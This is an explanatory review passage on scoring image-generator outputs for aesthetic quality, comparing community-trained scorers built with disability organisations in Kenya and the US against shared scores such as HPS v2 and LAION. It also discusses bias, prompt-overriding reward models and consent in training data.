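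Each organisation collected and described 400 photographs of its community. The researchers drew 100 of these descriptions at random and had three image generators make a picture from each. They then asked the organisation's designated representative, the community lead, to rate the 300 pictures from 1 to 5. The leads rated pictures one at a time because they found it hard to compare different failures, such as a picture that infantilises a disabled person and one that leaves out the disability. The researchers fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Phi-4-Multimodal, on 70% of each lead's ratings and used the rest to pick the best version.

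For the final test, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts per community, and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures. The table shows how well each scorer's ranking matched the lead's, measured by Kendall's tau, which is the share of picture pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, a tau of 0.50 means that 75% of pairs were in the same order as in the lead's ranking.

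| Scorer | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAScore (match to prompt) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| HPS v2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 without the ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

The model learned something from the ratings, since it outperformed the version without them by a statistically significant margin for all three communities. Its advantage over LLaVAScore was not significant for any community after correction for multiple tests. HPS v2's raters answered a different question, so its low figures don't show that their taste differed from that of the leads.

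The researchers then used the scorers as filters. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of the pictures that the leads had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of those bad pictures, but they also rejected 10% to 31% of the good ones.

### Can one person speak for a community?

In ordinary aesthetic datasets, one person's rating poorly predicts other people's ratings. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad estimate that two people's ratings of the same images would correlate at 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the dataset, while the average ratings of two separate groups would correlate at 0.84 to 0.96.

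Community Scorers argues that its leads were not ordinary raters. The lead for people with vision impairments spent three months on the project, which began with a 16-person workshop and later included consultations with more than 50 community members around Kenya. The paper treats the lead's ratings as decisions the community had authorized the lead to make, rather than as a sample of the community's opinions.

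That is a reasonable basis for letting a lead decide, but it doesn't show that other members would rate the pictures the same way. The same lead rated both the training and the test pictures, so a scorer could do well on the test by learning the lead's personal quirks. The researchers don't report having several other members rate the test pictures, which would let them separate those quirks from views the community shares. They also don't report scoring the American pictures with the Kenyan short-stature scorer, and vice versa, which would show whether the scorers had learned something specific to each community.

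The researchers checked one lead's consistency by having the lead for people with vision impairments rate some pictures again six months later. The two sets of ratings agreed at 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. In several cases, the lead had noticed a mistake they missed the first time, such as a blindfold. The researchers interpret the changes as improving judgement rather than random noise, but the scorer still learned from ratings that the lead would later have changed.

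Relying on one person also leaves no backup. Accuracy levelled off at around 300 ratings, but one community did not provide that many, and its scorer was unreliable. A substitute could have supplied the missing ratings, but would have lacked the authority the lead had built through consultation.

This method takes much more human work than computing. Each organisation took part for three to four months under a paid contract, while training a scorer took two to three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The researchers also removed the most offensive pictures to protect the leads, so the scorers may be unreliable on such pictures.

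### Measuring named properties

Taylor and colleagues argue that any single number for aesthetic quality will be "deeply flawed" and that researchers should instead measure named properties, such as photorealism, without treating more of a property as better. Developers could then state which visual values a generator favours, and artists could choose one that suits their work. There are precedents for this approach. The AVA dataset groups photo contests into 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure, and Tencent designed its generator Hunyuan-DiT to be good at Chinese visual elements.

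A descriptive name can be wrong, as "photorealism" seems to be for the LAION predictor. A measure of realism would need its own test against people's judgements of how realistic pictures look.

Splitting a score into properties doesn't make it neutral either. VisionReward, another scorer, rates pictures on separate dimensions such as lighting and colour, then combines the ratings into an overall score. Guo and colleagues object that it overemphasises brightness and positive emotion. Whoever combines the properties has to decide how much each one counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. A developer can leave that decision to users, as AttriCtrl does by letting them set the brightness, detail or realism of a picture.

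Taylor and colleagues expect companies to resist. A company that wants to call its generator the best has little reason to admit that different generators suit different purposes.

### The case for a shared score

Guo and colleagues make the strongest objection to a universal standard: it can override what a user asks for. They collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. For each one, they wrote a caption naming the effect, then generated a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left the effect out. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that asked for the effect, and the clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

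Generators tuned with such scores can behave similarly. DanceFlux, which was tuned with HPS v2.1 and CLIP, was given pairs of prompts, one ordinary and one asking for an unconventional look. In about 64% of pairs, the picture it made for the unconventional prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made for the ordinary one. Guo and colleagues worry that people will adapt to what the generator makes easy, which they call "reversed alignment".

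They consider the objection that a default most people like is a practical choice. They answer that minorities shouldn't have to give up their tastes for the majority, and that Google's Nano Banana can make both conventional and unconventional pictures well. But they accept that a system may follow general taste when the user hasn't asked for anything else. Their argument therefore mainly supports obeying the prompt, and gives less help to someone who types "a wedding" and gets another culture's idea of a beautiful one.

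One reason to keep a shared score for such cases is that people's tastes overlap. For Western paintings, the average taste of Japanese and Chinese raters was almost interchangeable with that of the LAPIS raters. A shared score also lets researchers compare generators on the same scale, and it costs far less than consulting each community for months.

Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, agrees that average taste tends towards kitsch, such as sunsets and rich colours, and that interesting art often violates average expectations. But he warns that scorers fitted to each person, such as PAMELA's, could create "aesthetic echo chambers" in which people see only what they already like and no longer share a visual culture. His argument is speculative and applies more to personal scorers than to those a whole community shares.

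Group scorers risk stereotyping people. In the three datasets that Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad studied, people's recorded profiles did not help predict whether they would rate above or below the average. Their own ratings of other images explained 18% to 31% of the variation in how far they departed from it. The test covers how generously people rate in general, not which kinds of image they like, but it gives developers little reason to infer a person's taste from age or nationality.

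Telling a model to rate images as a member of a group is the cheapest way to simulate that group, but it can be worse than using no group at all. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad told a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to rate images as people with given profiles. On photographs in the EVA dataset, the harshest real raters were amateur photographers and people aged 21 to 25. The model instead gave higher ratings the older and more experienced the imagined viewer was. Its written comments still differed enough for a simple program to detect the viewer's photographic experience, so a developer who judged the simulation by its comments would have been misled. The researchers tested one small, older model and invited it to let the profile affect how generously it rated, so other set-ups may do better.

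Developers can use several scorers without assigning anyone to a group or guessing which version a particular user wants. When filtering a training set, they could keep an image if at least one community's scorer rates it above the threshold. In the earlier example, this rule keeps the vivid, muted and in-between versions, while averaging the scores keeps only the in-between one. This less strict filter would probably let through more flawed images, and the generator would still need a default.

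### When inclusion does harm

A higher score does not always benefit the people or artists concerned. The LAION predictor favours images whose captions mention women, so a filter built on it puts more pictures of women into training sets. Taylor and colleagues expect this to increase the risk of sexual abuse imagery, because people already widely use image generators to make nude pictures of women without their consent. They have not tested the link and call for research on it.

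Many of the images that LAION's strictest filter kept came from independent artists and photographers, who did not agree to train a technology that may compete with them. If a developer corrected a scorer so that more West African or Islamic art passed the filter, more artists from those traditions would also have their work used for training without their agreement.

Consent and control can reduce this harm. The organisations in the Community Scorers project chose their own photographs and decide who may use them. A developer who scrapes the same kinds of pictures from the web could make a training set look equally diverse, but the people in the pictures would have no say in how they are used.
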